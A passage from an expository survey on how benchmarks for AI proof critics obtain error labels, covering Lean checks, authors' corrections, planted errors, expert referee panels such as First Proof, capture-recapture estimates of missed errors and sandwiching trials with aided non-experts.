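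The gap seems to be in step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and counts the roots as if every pair had its own. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 are both 6². The Lean code for step 5 already used such a set, which may be why that step failed. The benchmark's label is step 5, so it marked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrong for placing the first error at step 6 and gave the small critic full credit for returning 5. The other two commercial models accepted every step, so they missed the error under either label.

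One case is not enough to estimate how many of the 26 labels are wrong. Experts would need about 66 hours to label and review all 26 at Hard2Verify's pace. Until they do, a score of 80% is hard to interpret. If 43% of the incorrect proofs had misplaced labels, as the second audit would suggest, a perfect critic would match only about 78% of the benchmark's labels.

### Errors that authors have corrected

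Mathematicians often post a paper online before a journal has reviewed it, and replace it if they find a mistake. The note they attach to the new version sometimes names the faulty result. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* builds ArxivMathGradingBench from such notes. It searches the notes on papers first posted between 2023 and 2025, narrows the results with a small model, and checks the candidates by hand until it has 100 papers with 109 disclosed errors.

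A critic receives the whole paper and lists the locations of possible errors. A model then checks whether any of these match the location in the author's note, such as "Lemma 4.1".

The errors are natural and come from research mathematics, where few annotators could have found them. They vary widely in importance but all count equally. One author wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong and that nobody now knew whether the paper's main result was true. Another corrected a calculation without changing the main results. A third mentioned only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma.

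The notes show where the errors are but often not what they are, so a critic can name the right lemma for the wrong reason and still get credit. The same team's FirstProofGradingBench, which is much smaller and based on referees' reports, also records the reasons.

The larger problem is that an author's note lists only the errors that the author found and chose to disclose. Suppose a critic reports five errors in a paper. One matches the author's note, two are real errors that nobody has noticed, and two are false alarms. The critic's precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 3/5 (60%), but the benchmark records 1/5 (20%) because it counts every unmatched report as false. Recorded precision is therefore a lower bound on true precision, apart from any mistakes in the matching. Finding more undisclosed errors would not raise a critic's recorded precision and could lower it.

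The share of known errors that a critic finds is easier to interpret. The team tested GPT-5.4 mini in two ways, pooling the reports from eight runs each time, and it missed about 40% of the known errors both times. With 109 known errors, that figure is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. It also covers only errors that someone eventually noticed, which may be easier to find than the rest.

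Every paper in the set contains an error, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate. A critic that listed every lemma in every paper would find all 109 errors, and only its low precision would count against it. The authors' corrections are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

Retracted papers are another possible source of labels, with similar drawbacks. Xi, Rao and colleagues point out in *FLAWS* (2025) that retraction notes often don't identify the exact error, and that a withdrawn paper nobody reviewed may contain other errors.

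### Checking a proof in blocks

In one of the two methods tested on the corrected papers, the model reads the whole paper and lists its errors. The other method, pseudo-formalisation, first rewrites the proof as separate blocks to make it easier to check. Each block is still in ordinary language and has its own assumptions, conclusion and argument.

The model then checks one block at a time, assuming any earlier results the block uses are correct. Another call to the model reviews the objections, discards those that are trivial or that the rewriting caused, and matches the rest to places in the original. The process runs several times, and an objection from any run counts.

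In one olympiad proof, an early block showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The two claims were far apart in the original proof, but the rewritten lemma listed the earlier result among its assumptions, and the model detected the difference.

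On the corrected papers, this method found more of the known errors than reading the whole paper, and made fewer unmatched reports. On Hard2Verify, both methods caught about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the block method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. Dividing the work was not enough by itself, because a model that checked each original step in a separate call, without rewriting, needed about 56 calls per solution to catch as many errors as one ordinary reading. The review of objections mattered even more, because without it the block method did worse than ordinary reading.

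The main risk is that the model rewriting a proof will silently repair a weak argument, removing the error before anyone checks for it. To prevent this, the team compared each rewritten proof with the original, but this improved the results only slightly.

### Planting errors in correct work

As with planted bugs in code, whoever plants an error in a proof knows where it is. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* from PRM800K solutions in which human labellers had marked every step as correct. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to include particular kinds of error, such as a missing condition, a contradiction between steps, or a rule that holds only in another setting. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. All but 165 of the solutions contain an error.

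Five volunteers checked 10% of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the rest are similar, up to about 500 solutions may have a faulty change. In a separate test, people scored 83.8 out of 100 on the benchmark's combined measure, so they also disagreed with many labels. The best model at the time scored 68.8.

Some of that disagreement may come from different definitions of an error. In about a quarter of the solutions, the planted flaw is a redundant step or circular reasoning. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not make a solution incorrect, so a critic looking for incorrect steps would reasonably accept them. This probably helps explain why none of the four commercial models in the LeanPRM study located the first error in even half of the solutions.

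Xi and colleagues instead planted errors in research papers accepted for a 2025 machine learning conference. A model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, listed each paper's main claims, then changed the text to undermine one of them, editing several passages if necessary to keep the paper consistent. The resulting dataset, FLAWS, contains 713 papers with one such error each.

To remove easy errors, the team gave each altered paper to a new copy of the model that had inserted the error and told it that one of the claims was now broken. They discarded any error that the copy found. After this and the other filters, 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 remained. Annotators then examined 59 errors by each model and judged 57 of GPT-5's and 53 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's valid.

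The best critic, GPT-5, included the planted error among its ten suggestions for 39.1% of the papers and ranked it first for 9.0%. The filter lowers these scores because it keeps only errors that a strong model has already missed. It does not seem to have handicapped GPT-5 unfairly. GPT-5 found fewer of the errors it had planted itself than of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro (30.9% against 44.0%), but all four other critics also found GPT-5's errors harder to detect.

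### Why the original must be correct

If a proof or program already contains an error before a researcher plants one, a critic can lose credit for finding the existing error. Suppose step 2 of a proof has a flaw that nobody noticed, and a researcher plants another in step 6. The label is 6, so a critic that correctly returns 2 is marked wrong.

Song and colleagues had good protection against this, because people had already checked every step of their solutions and the final answers were known. The reference solutions that Ospanov and colleagues altered are probably sound too. Xi and colleagues relied on peer review, which is weaker protection. They allowed each critic ten suggestions, so that a critic that reported one real error could still report the planted one, but if a paper had several real errors, the planted one could still be left off the list.

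In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units cannot match. They also tested critics on unaltered copies, which are needed to measure how often a critic objects to sound work.

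The best critics found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Most of the capable critics found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most systems' objections were clearly false. But a review that relied on models and software judged 30% of the stronger systems' mathematical objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues call the share of objections that are false the false-positive rate, but it does not measure how many sound papers a critic would reject.

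### Why planted errors can be easier or stranger than natural ones

A planted error often clashes with the text around it. For example, step 0 in a correct version of the n³ − n proof gives the factors n − 1, n and n + 1. If someone changes n + 1 to n + 2 in that step only, step 1 still refers to n + 1, and a critic can notice the mismatch without multiplying anything out. An author who believed the factor was n + 2 would probably have used it in step 1 as well.

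Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by editing several passages together. But a more elaborate change can produce something no author would write, or something that isn't an error. Some of the changes their annotators rejected only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one author checked 40 planted errors that had passed automatic filters and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors.

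Researchers who plant errors can include enough of each kind to compare critics on them, as Ospanov and colleagues did to study particular flaws. But the mix then depends on which kinds the researchers chose to include, and Zubeldia and colleagues caution that their planted errors may not match those that occur naturally in papers.

Knowing an error's location does not settle how serious it is, either. Ospanov and colleagues had a model damage solutions so that each would deserve a chosen mark out of 7. Experts graded 50 of these solutions and gave the intended mark in 67% of cases.

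To test whether planted errors are a fair substitute for natural ones, researchers could run the same critics on both, in proofs of similar difficulty. If the critics ranked in the same order on both, planted errors could at least be used to compare them, even if the scores were too high or too low.

| Source of the label | What fixes the label | What it can miss | What a critic's score means |
|---|---|---|---|
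| Proof checker (LeanPRM) | The first Lean command that fails, once a model has ruled out a purely formal cause | Gaps in the prose that Lean fills; it can also flag sound steps | Agreement with the checker and its conventions |
| Authors' corrections (ArxivMathGradingBench) | The result named in the author's note | Errors that nobody noticed or disclosed | The share of known errors found, with a lower bound on precision |
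| Planted errors (PRMBench, FLAWS) | The passage that someone changed | Errors already in the original | Skill at finding that kind of change, with false alarms measurable only on clean text |

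## Whether labels can test critics on reasoning beyond the annotators

Except for those from Lean, the labels described so far depend on a person who could check the reasoning or knew where the error was. AI systems now write research-level proofs that few mathematicians can follow, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone can label such proofs well enough to test a critic.

### The sceptical argument

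The argument has three premises:

1. A first-error label of 7 makes two claims, that step 7 is wrong and that steps 0 to 6 are right. A label of −1 claims that every step is right.
2. An annotator can vouch that a step is right only by checking it.
3. If the reasoning is hard enough, it contains steps that the annotators cannot check.

When a proof or program is beyond the annotators' competence, their label for the first error is a guess, and a critic's score measures how often the critic makes the same guess.

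This is a serious objection to labels of −1, which mean that every step is right. It is too strong for a label of 7, because an annotator may be able to prove that step 7 is wrong without following the rest of the proof. An earlier step might be wrong too, but the annotator would still have shown that the proof is flawed and that its first error comes no later than step 7.

### Lack of time, specialist knowledge or skill

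Annotators can fall short for different reasons. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had specialists referee AI-written proofs of research problems. One proof, about lattices, was correct, but a referee warned that its entangled technical arguments made it hard to check line by line, so that referee mainly needed more time.

Another proof, which required specialist knowledge, had to show that a randomly disturbed system has at most one stable long-run distribution. The model cited a theorem as if it guaranteed a property at every point, but the theorem guarantees it only at almost every point, which allows exceptions of total probability zero. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate, but all three referees recommended rejection.

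Sometimes even the right specialists cannot settle a step. A proof about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature. The referees found that the literature did not contain it. After spending a lot of time on the claim, they thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

Annotators can get more time and specialist knowledge through money and recruitment, so the sceptical argument applies fully only to cases like the matroid proof. Even there, the referees could confidently say that the proof did not justify the step, which is enough for a label under a strict rule. Similarly, a proof in probability relied on a lemma slightly stronger than a form of an open conjecture. The referees did not have to settle the conjecture to see that the lemma was not in the sources cited for it. A strict rule helps much less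 when the proof gives a long argument for every step, because the annotator then has to judge whether the argument works.

Lack of time may be the most common obstacle in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves about 216 that someone would have to read. Within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, and readers who take longer may find more errors.

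### Confirming an error is easier than finding it

One First Proof problem starts with any set of weights that add up to 1, each of which is kept independently with probability p. For which values of p is the chance that the kept weights total at least p always at least p? A reader who doesn't know how to answer this can still refute a proof that p = 0.6 works. With two weights of 1/2, the total reaches 0.6 only if both are kept, which happens with probability 0.36.

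The referees rejected one real submission on this problem after constructing an explicit counterexample to its main lemma. In a proof about maps between four-dimensional boxes, a referee noticed that enlarging every length by a factor c multiplied one side of each of two claimed inequalities by c⁴ and the other side by c⁵, so neither inequality could hold at every size. It may take an expert to think of such an objection, but many more people can check it once it is written down.

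A critic can supply an objection for a person to check. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in his own 2023 paper, in a section with a subtle calculation that he had wondered about for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol identified the theorem whose proof was wrong and explained why. With only five flagged cases, the true precision could be as low as 57%. He did not measure how many mistakes the AI missed.

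People can also recognise some false alarms easily. Li and colleagues reviewed an AI judge's 29 objections to proofs of Euclid's propositions and overturned three, which only required rereading the propositions. All three objections had the same cause. The propositions concerned only square numbers, but the judge objected that the AI's proofs didn't cover cubes, because it had compared them with a human proof that did.

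In harder cases, refuting an objection may mean showing that the disputed step is right, which brings back the original difficulty of judging the step. An audit of precision should therefore allow for objections that reviewers cannot settle. If a critic makes 20 objections, and reviewers confirm 12, refute 3 and cannot settle 5, its precision is between 12/20 (60%) and 17/20 (85%).

No similar audit can give the detection rate, because the rate's denominator includes errors that nobody has found. The acceptance rate has the same problem, because it requires proofs that are known to be valid. A team working beyond its competence can therefore measure how often a critic's objections are right, but it can't measure either of the two rates that make up balanced F1.

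Precision is a poor substitute on its own, since a critic that made a single safe objection in a hundred proofs would score 100%. But the team can still compare critics on the same proofs. Suppose reviewers confirm 30 errors reported by critic A and 18 by critic B. If the proofs contain N errors in total, the detection rates are 30/N and 18/N, so A's rate is 5/3 of B's even though N is unknown. The comparison could be unfair to a critic whose best objections are too subtle for the reviewers to confirm.

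### Estimating how many errors remain

In 1975 George Pólya suggested a way to estimate the total number of errors from the work of two proofreaders. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Klazar (2025) formally justifies the method in *Cardinalities in proofreading*.

Suppose a text has e errors. One reader finds each error with probability p and the other with probability q, independently. The first should find about a = pe errors, the second about b = qe, and both should find about c = pqe of the same ones. Then:

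ab/c ≈ (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e

If two reviewers of a set of proofs find 12 and 10 errors, with 8 in common, the first has found 80% of the second's errors. If that share holds for all the errors, the estimated total is 12 × 10/8 = 15. Together the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so about one error remains unfound. A critic that finds 9 of the errors would have an estimated detection rate of 9/15, or 60%.

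If the proofs also contained 10 errors that neither reviewer could see, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 8, and the estimate would still be 15, but there would be 25 errors in all.

| | Estimated from the counts | If there are 10 more hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 15 | 25 |
| Share found by the two reviewers | 93% | 56% |
| Detection rate of a critic that finds 9 | 60% | 36% |

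No one could tell the difference from the two reports. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, whenever the same errors are hard for both reviewers to find. If there are 10 errors that every reviewer finds and 10 that each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding, each will find 12 on average, with an average of 10.4 in common. The estimate is then about 14, but the true total is 20.

The method can also overestimate the number of errors. If an algebraist and an analyst each concentrate on their own part of a proof, they will find few errors in common, even if together they miss very little. If one finds 12 errors and the other 10, with only 4 in common, the estimate would be 30.

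Using AI critics as the two reviewers would not make them independent. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that wrong AI-written tests recur on the same problems across independent attempts, although its records do not show whether the mistakes were identical. A high capture-recapture estimate of the remaining errors is therefore a good reason to keep looking, unless the reviewers divided the work, but a low one is weak evidence that the labels are complete.

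### How far First Proof's referees agreed

For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They gave the problems to four AI systems, which produced 39 proofs rather than 40 because one system failed on one problem for technical reasons. Two or three specialists refereed each proof, from a pool of about 30, without knowing which system had written it.

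Each referee chose one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors asked whether the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. This question is a practical way to distinguish recoverable errors from fatal ones.

In their final decisions, the editors rated 5 proofs essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Their summaries describe few disagreements between referees, all between neighbouring ratings. For one proof in computability theory, one referee wanted minor revisions and another rated it essentially flawless. The referees of the matroid proof debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The summaries describe no case in which one referee would have passed a proof that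 another would have failed.

That is better agreement than most of the studies of olympiad proofs found, but several things may have raised it. Many of the failures were obvious to a specialist. Two submissions tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer, and another cited a paper for a theorem equivalent to the problem, though the paper contains no such theorem. The referees also worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. Finally, the agreement was on verdicts, and annotators agree on verdicts much more often than on the location of an error.

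The referees did most of their work at a two-day meeting. If they divided it evenly over two eight-hour days, each referee had between four and six hours per proof. In an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Abouzaid described one of the main findings as "how hard it is to check these solutions". The AI systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the difficult ones, sometimes with a citation that did not support the claim. A referee therefore had to know the literature as well as follow the argument.

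A third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems, five systems and 30 referees. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a label builder can tell a mathematical error from a missing citation. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or higher counted as correct. First Proof (2026) introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

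The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and the others solved seven, four, three and none. One system declined five problems. If the other four submitted a proof for every problem, there were 45 proofs, 23 correct and 22 incorrect, which is a good balance for testing critics. But ten of the 22 incorrect proofs came from the weakest system and only one came from ProofCouncil. As AI systems improve, the errors that matter most for these tests will become harder to collect, and a benchmark may have to rely on the failures of weaker systems.

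### Turning referee reports into FirstProofGradingBench

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* turns the second batch into a benchmark called FirstProofGradingBench. The benchmark excludes one system's proofs because they contained so many errors. Of the rest, it includes only proofs that every referee rated essentially flawless or that every referee failed. GPT-5.5 then combined the referees' reports into one list of errors per proof, with an exact quotation and an explanation for each error. The benchmark contains 16 proofs with 24 errors.

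The published decisions show the effect of this selection. The table is based on the assumption that the discarded system was Princeton's Momus, because the editors rejected nine of Momus's ten proofs and the totals match when it is excluded.

| Editors' decision | All proofs | After dropping one system | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Minor revisions | 12 | 11 | 0 |
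| Major revisions or reject | 22 | 13 | 13 |

Requiring agreement removed 13 of the 16 proofs that had passed and none of the 13 that had failed. The removed proofs included every one that needed minor revisions, some for a small mathematical error and others only for poor citations or writing. The benchmark therefore tests whether critics can tell clear failures from nearly perfect proofs, and omits the cases in between, where a critic has to judge how much a defect matters. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the task is probably easier than judging the whole batch.

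Only three valid proofs remain, too few to measure an acceptance rate. A critic that accepted all three could still have a true rate as low as 44%.

The team instead measured precision and recall, the share of the 24 errors that a critic found for the right reason. When GPT-5.5 read each proof directly, its recall was 0.54 and its precision 0.76. With the pseudo-formal method, which checks a rewritten proof in blocks, recall rose to 0.66, a gain of about three errors, and precision was 0.77. After further runs, recall reached 0.71 with the blocks but hardly changed without them. With only 24 errors, the margin of error on a recall of 0.66 is about 19 percentage points, so the benchmark cannot distinguish critics of similar ability.

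GPT-5.5 combined the referees' reports into labels, acted as the critic and judged whether the critic's objections matched the labels. All three remaining systems had used a version of the same model to write most of the proofs. If GPT-5.5 tends to overlook a certain kind of error, it could have made that error when writing a proof and missed it as the critic. The referees' reports protect against this only where a referee noticed the error.

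The team says it can measure precision directly because it treats the list of errors as complete. The sceptical argument applies here, since a referee who finds that a key theorem does not exist has enough reason to reject the proof and may not look for smaller errors further down. Recall of 0.66 and precision of 0.77 correspond to roughly 16 matched objections and 5 unmatched ones, if each matched objection concerns a different error. If three of the five were real errors that the referees had not recorded, precision would be 19/21, or 90%, and recall 19/27, or 70%. The original referees could check the five objections with little work, since they would only need to confirm or refute each one.

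The reports would also allow a capture-recapture estimate, because GPT-5.5 recorded which referees raised each error. The conversations between referees would make the estimate less reliable, as would any tendency to stop reading after a fatal error.

### What reviewers of OpenAI's proofs could vouch for

The First Proof organisers already had a human proof of every problem to compare against, but no such proof existed for the new results in *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscript with its help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs of the results.

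*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the ten chapters. In these assessments, no confirmed substantive error in a main result remains. But the reviewers differed in what they checked and how thoroughly, as four of the chapters show.

| Chapter | What reviewers could support | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1, on a bound related to sphere packing | One recalculated the central constant, about 0.604 | A fresh derivation of all the analytic estimates |
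| 4, on a conjecture about operator algebras | The single assessment judged the main construction sound | A second opinion |
| 7, on the difficulty of lattice problems | The structure of the argument and its exponents | Some abbreviated calculations |
| 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Neither assessment confirmed an error | Several analytic steps too compressed to check fully |

One reviewer of chapter 8 recommended minor revisions and the other recommended major revisions. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete" rather than averaging the two recommendations. This means that nobody has checked it deeply enough to call the relevant steps right or wrong. They distinguish this category from a confirmed error, an unresolved gap and an omission that a reader can fill.

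First-error labels have no equivalent category. An annotator who finds nothing wrong in chapter 8 would have to return −1, the same label as for a proof in which someone had checked every line. A benchmark could avoid this by recording each step as right, wrong or unchecked. Suppose annotators of a 12-step proof find steps 1–7 and 9 right, confirm an error in step 10 and leave step 8 unchecked. The first error is then in either step 8 or step 10. A critic that returned 3 or accepted the proof would be wrong, but one that returned 8 would get no score until somebody had checked that step. The benchmark would have fewer scored cases, but it would not record guesses as labels.

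Later results support some of OpenAI's conclusions, but they don't settle the labels for its proofs, just as knowing the final answer to a maths problem doesn't settle whether each step is correct. For chapter 7, another researcher proved a stronger theorem, which implies the original one if the definitions and assumptions match. For chapter 4, a different counterexample shows that the conjecture is false, but it provides only one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI claimed an infinite family.

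In an early audit described in Chapter 6, reviewers objected to a condition that seemed to point the wrong way. The original formula had a bar over one symbol, which changed "success" to "failure", and software had dropped the bar when extracting the text from a PDF. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even support a counterexample to it, but that formula was not in the manuscript. The reviewers withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Annotators who confirm a critic's counterexample should therefore check it against the original document, especially if the critic read an extracted version.

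Sienicki and Sienicki organised the reviews and wrote some of them, including the one with the withdrawn objection. They also used AI to help write the audit, and they caution that the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers.

### Specialist panels and smaller parts

The most direct reply to the sceptic is to recruit better annotators. A specialist panel can certify the errors it finds and explains. When it finds none, it certifies only that two or three qualified people read the proof for a certain time without seeing a problem. Treating that proof as valid means extrapolating from the panel's record on known errors. Sienicki and Sienicki point to an earlier case in which OpenAI reassessed one of its First Proof attempts, at first considered likely to be correct, after criticism from experts and others.

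A panel may also be impossible to assemble if a proof combines fields that no single person knows. Splitting the proof could help, because a probabilist could check one lemma and an algebraist another. The pseudo-formal method already divides proofs into smaller parts. The team proves that, if the blocks are short and not deeply nested, the amount of text a checker needs at one time does not grow with the length of the proof.

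That result limits how much a checker has to read, but it doesn't limit the mathematics the checker needs to know. A lemma that would settle an open conjecture is just as hard in a block of its own. The blocks also need enough context. When the team had a model judge each step of the Hard2Verify proofs, its precision and recall were both worse when it saw only the step and the problem statement than when it saw the whole solution.

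Checking a block shows that its conclusion follows from its stated assumptions. To conclude that the original proof is valid, one also has to trust that the rewriting changed nothing, the blocks fit together and no checker made a mistake. If ten checks are each 98% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 82%. Someone also has to check that the theorem proved is the one the problem asked for. One First Proof submission proved a weaker theorem, and every block of such a proof could be valid.

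### Formal checking

Lean can check steps that no annotator could follow. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accepted formal proof shows that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms, definitions and libraries. It does not show that the statement means what the author intended. A person still has to check that, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so this is much less work than checking the proof by hand. The check does not happen automatically, however. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

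Formal proofs can settle some disputes between a critic and an author, however advanced the mathematics. If a critic says that a lemma is false, a Lean proof of a faithful formal version shows that the critic is wrong, and a Lean proof of its negation shows that the critic is right. But if the critic objects that the written proof doesn't adequately justify a true lemma, a formal proof of the lemma cannot settle the dispute.

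For example, the main result of Chapter 8 in OpenAI's collection has a Lean proof, but reviewers could not fully verify the written argument. A benchmark could use the chapter to test whether critics wrongly call the theorem false, but not whether they find the first unjustified step. The audits of LeanPRM suggest that Lean could not reliably supply the step labels either.

### Comparing aided non-experts with experts

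Another approach is to test a labelling method where experts can check the labels, then use it where they cannot. Non-experts who could not label the proofs alone would label them with help from a critic. Experts would label the same proofs separately, and researchers would compare the two sets of labels. AI safety researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

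The closest evidence comes from code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* summarises the work of McAleese and colleagues on trained critics. In 63% of cases, reviewers preferred the critics' comments on natural errors to comments written by people. The critics also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless, which shows that a critic can help improve human labels. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone.

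These results show that critics can help people and that people can filter out some of a critic's false objections. The study did not compare aided non-experts with experts, so it does not show how close they come to expert performance. A trial for proofs would need to make that comparison separately for flawed and valid proofs. Aided non-experts might do well on flawed proofs when they only have to confirm a good objection, but still approve every proof in which the critic misses the error.

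The trial should also include cases in which the critic gives bad advice. Suppose students match the experts' label on 75 of 100 proofs with the critic's help, compared with 40 when they work alone. They could have learned to judge the objections, or they could have copied a critic that was right 75% of the time. If researchers gave them a wrong but plausible objection to each of another 20 valid proofs, how many of these objections they rejected would help to separate the two explanations. As with any AI that helps annotators, this critic should not be tested on the resulting labels.

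A successful trial shows that the method works for the people, proofs and critic tested. Using it on proofs that no expert can check assumes that its accuracy does not fall as proofs get harder. Researchers can test part of that assumption by repeating the trial at several levels, for example with undergraduates labelling olympiad proofs, then doctoral students labelling proofs in their own field, then mathematicians labelling First Proof submissions outside theirs. If accuracy falls steadily, researchers would have little reason to trust the method beyond the last level. If it holds steady, they have a stronger case for going one step further, but the most important errors are still those that the experts at the top level would also have missed.
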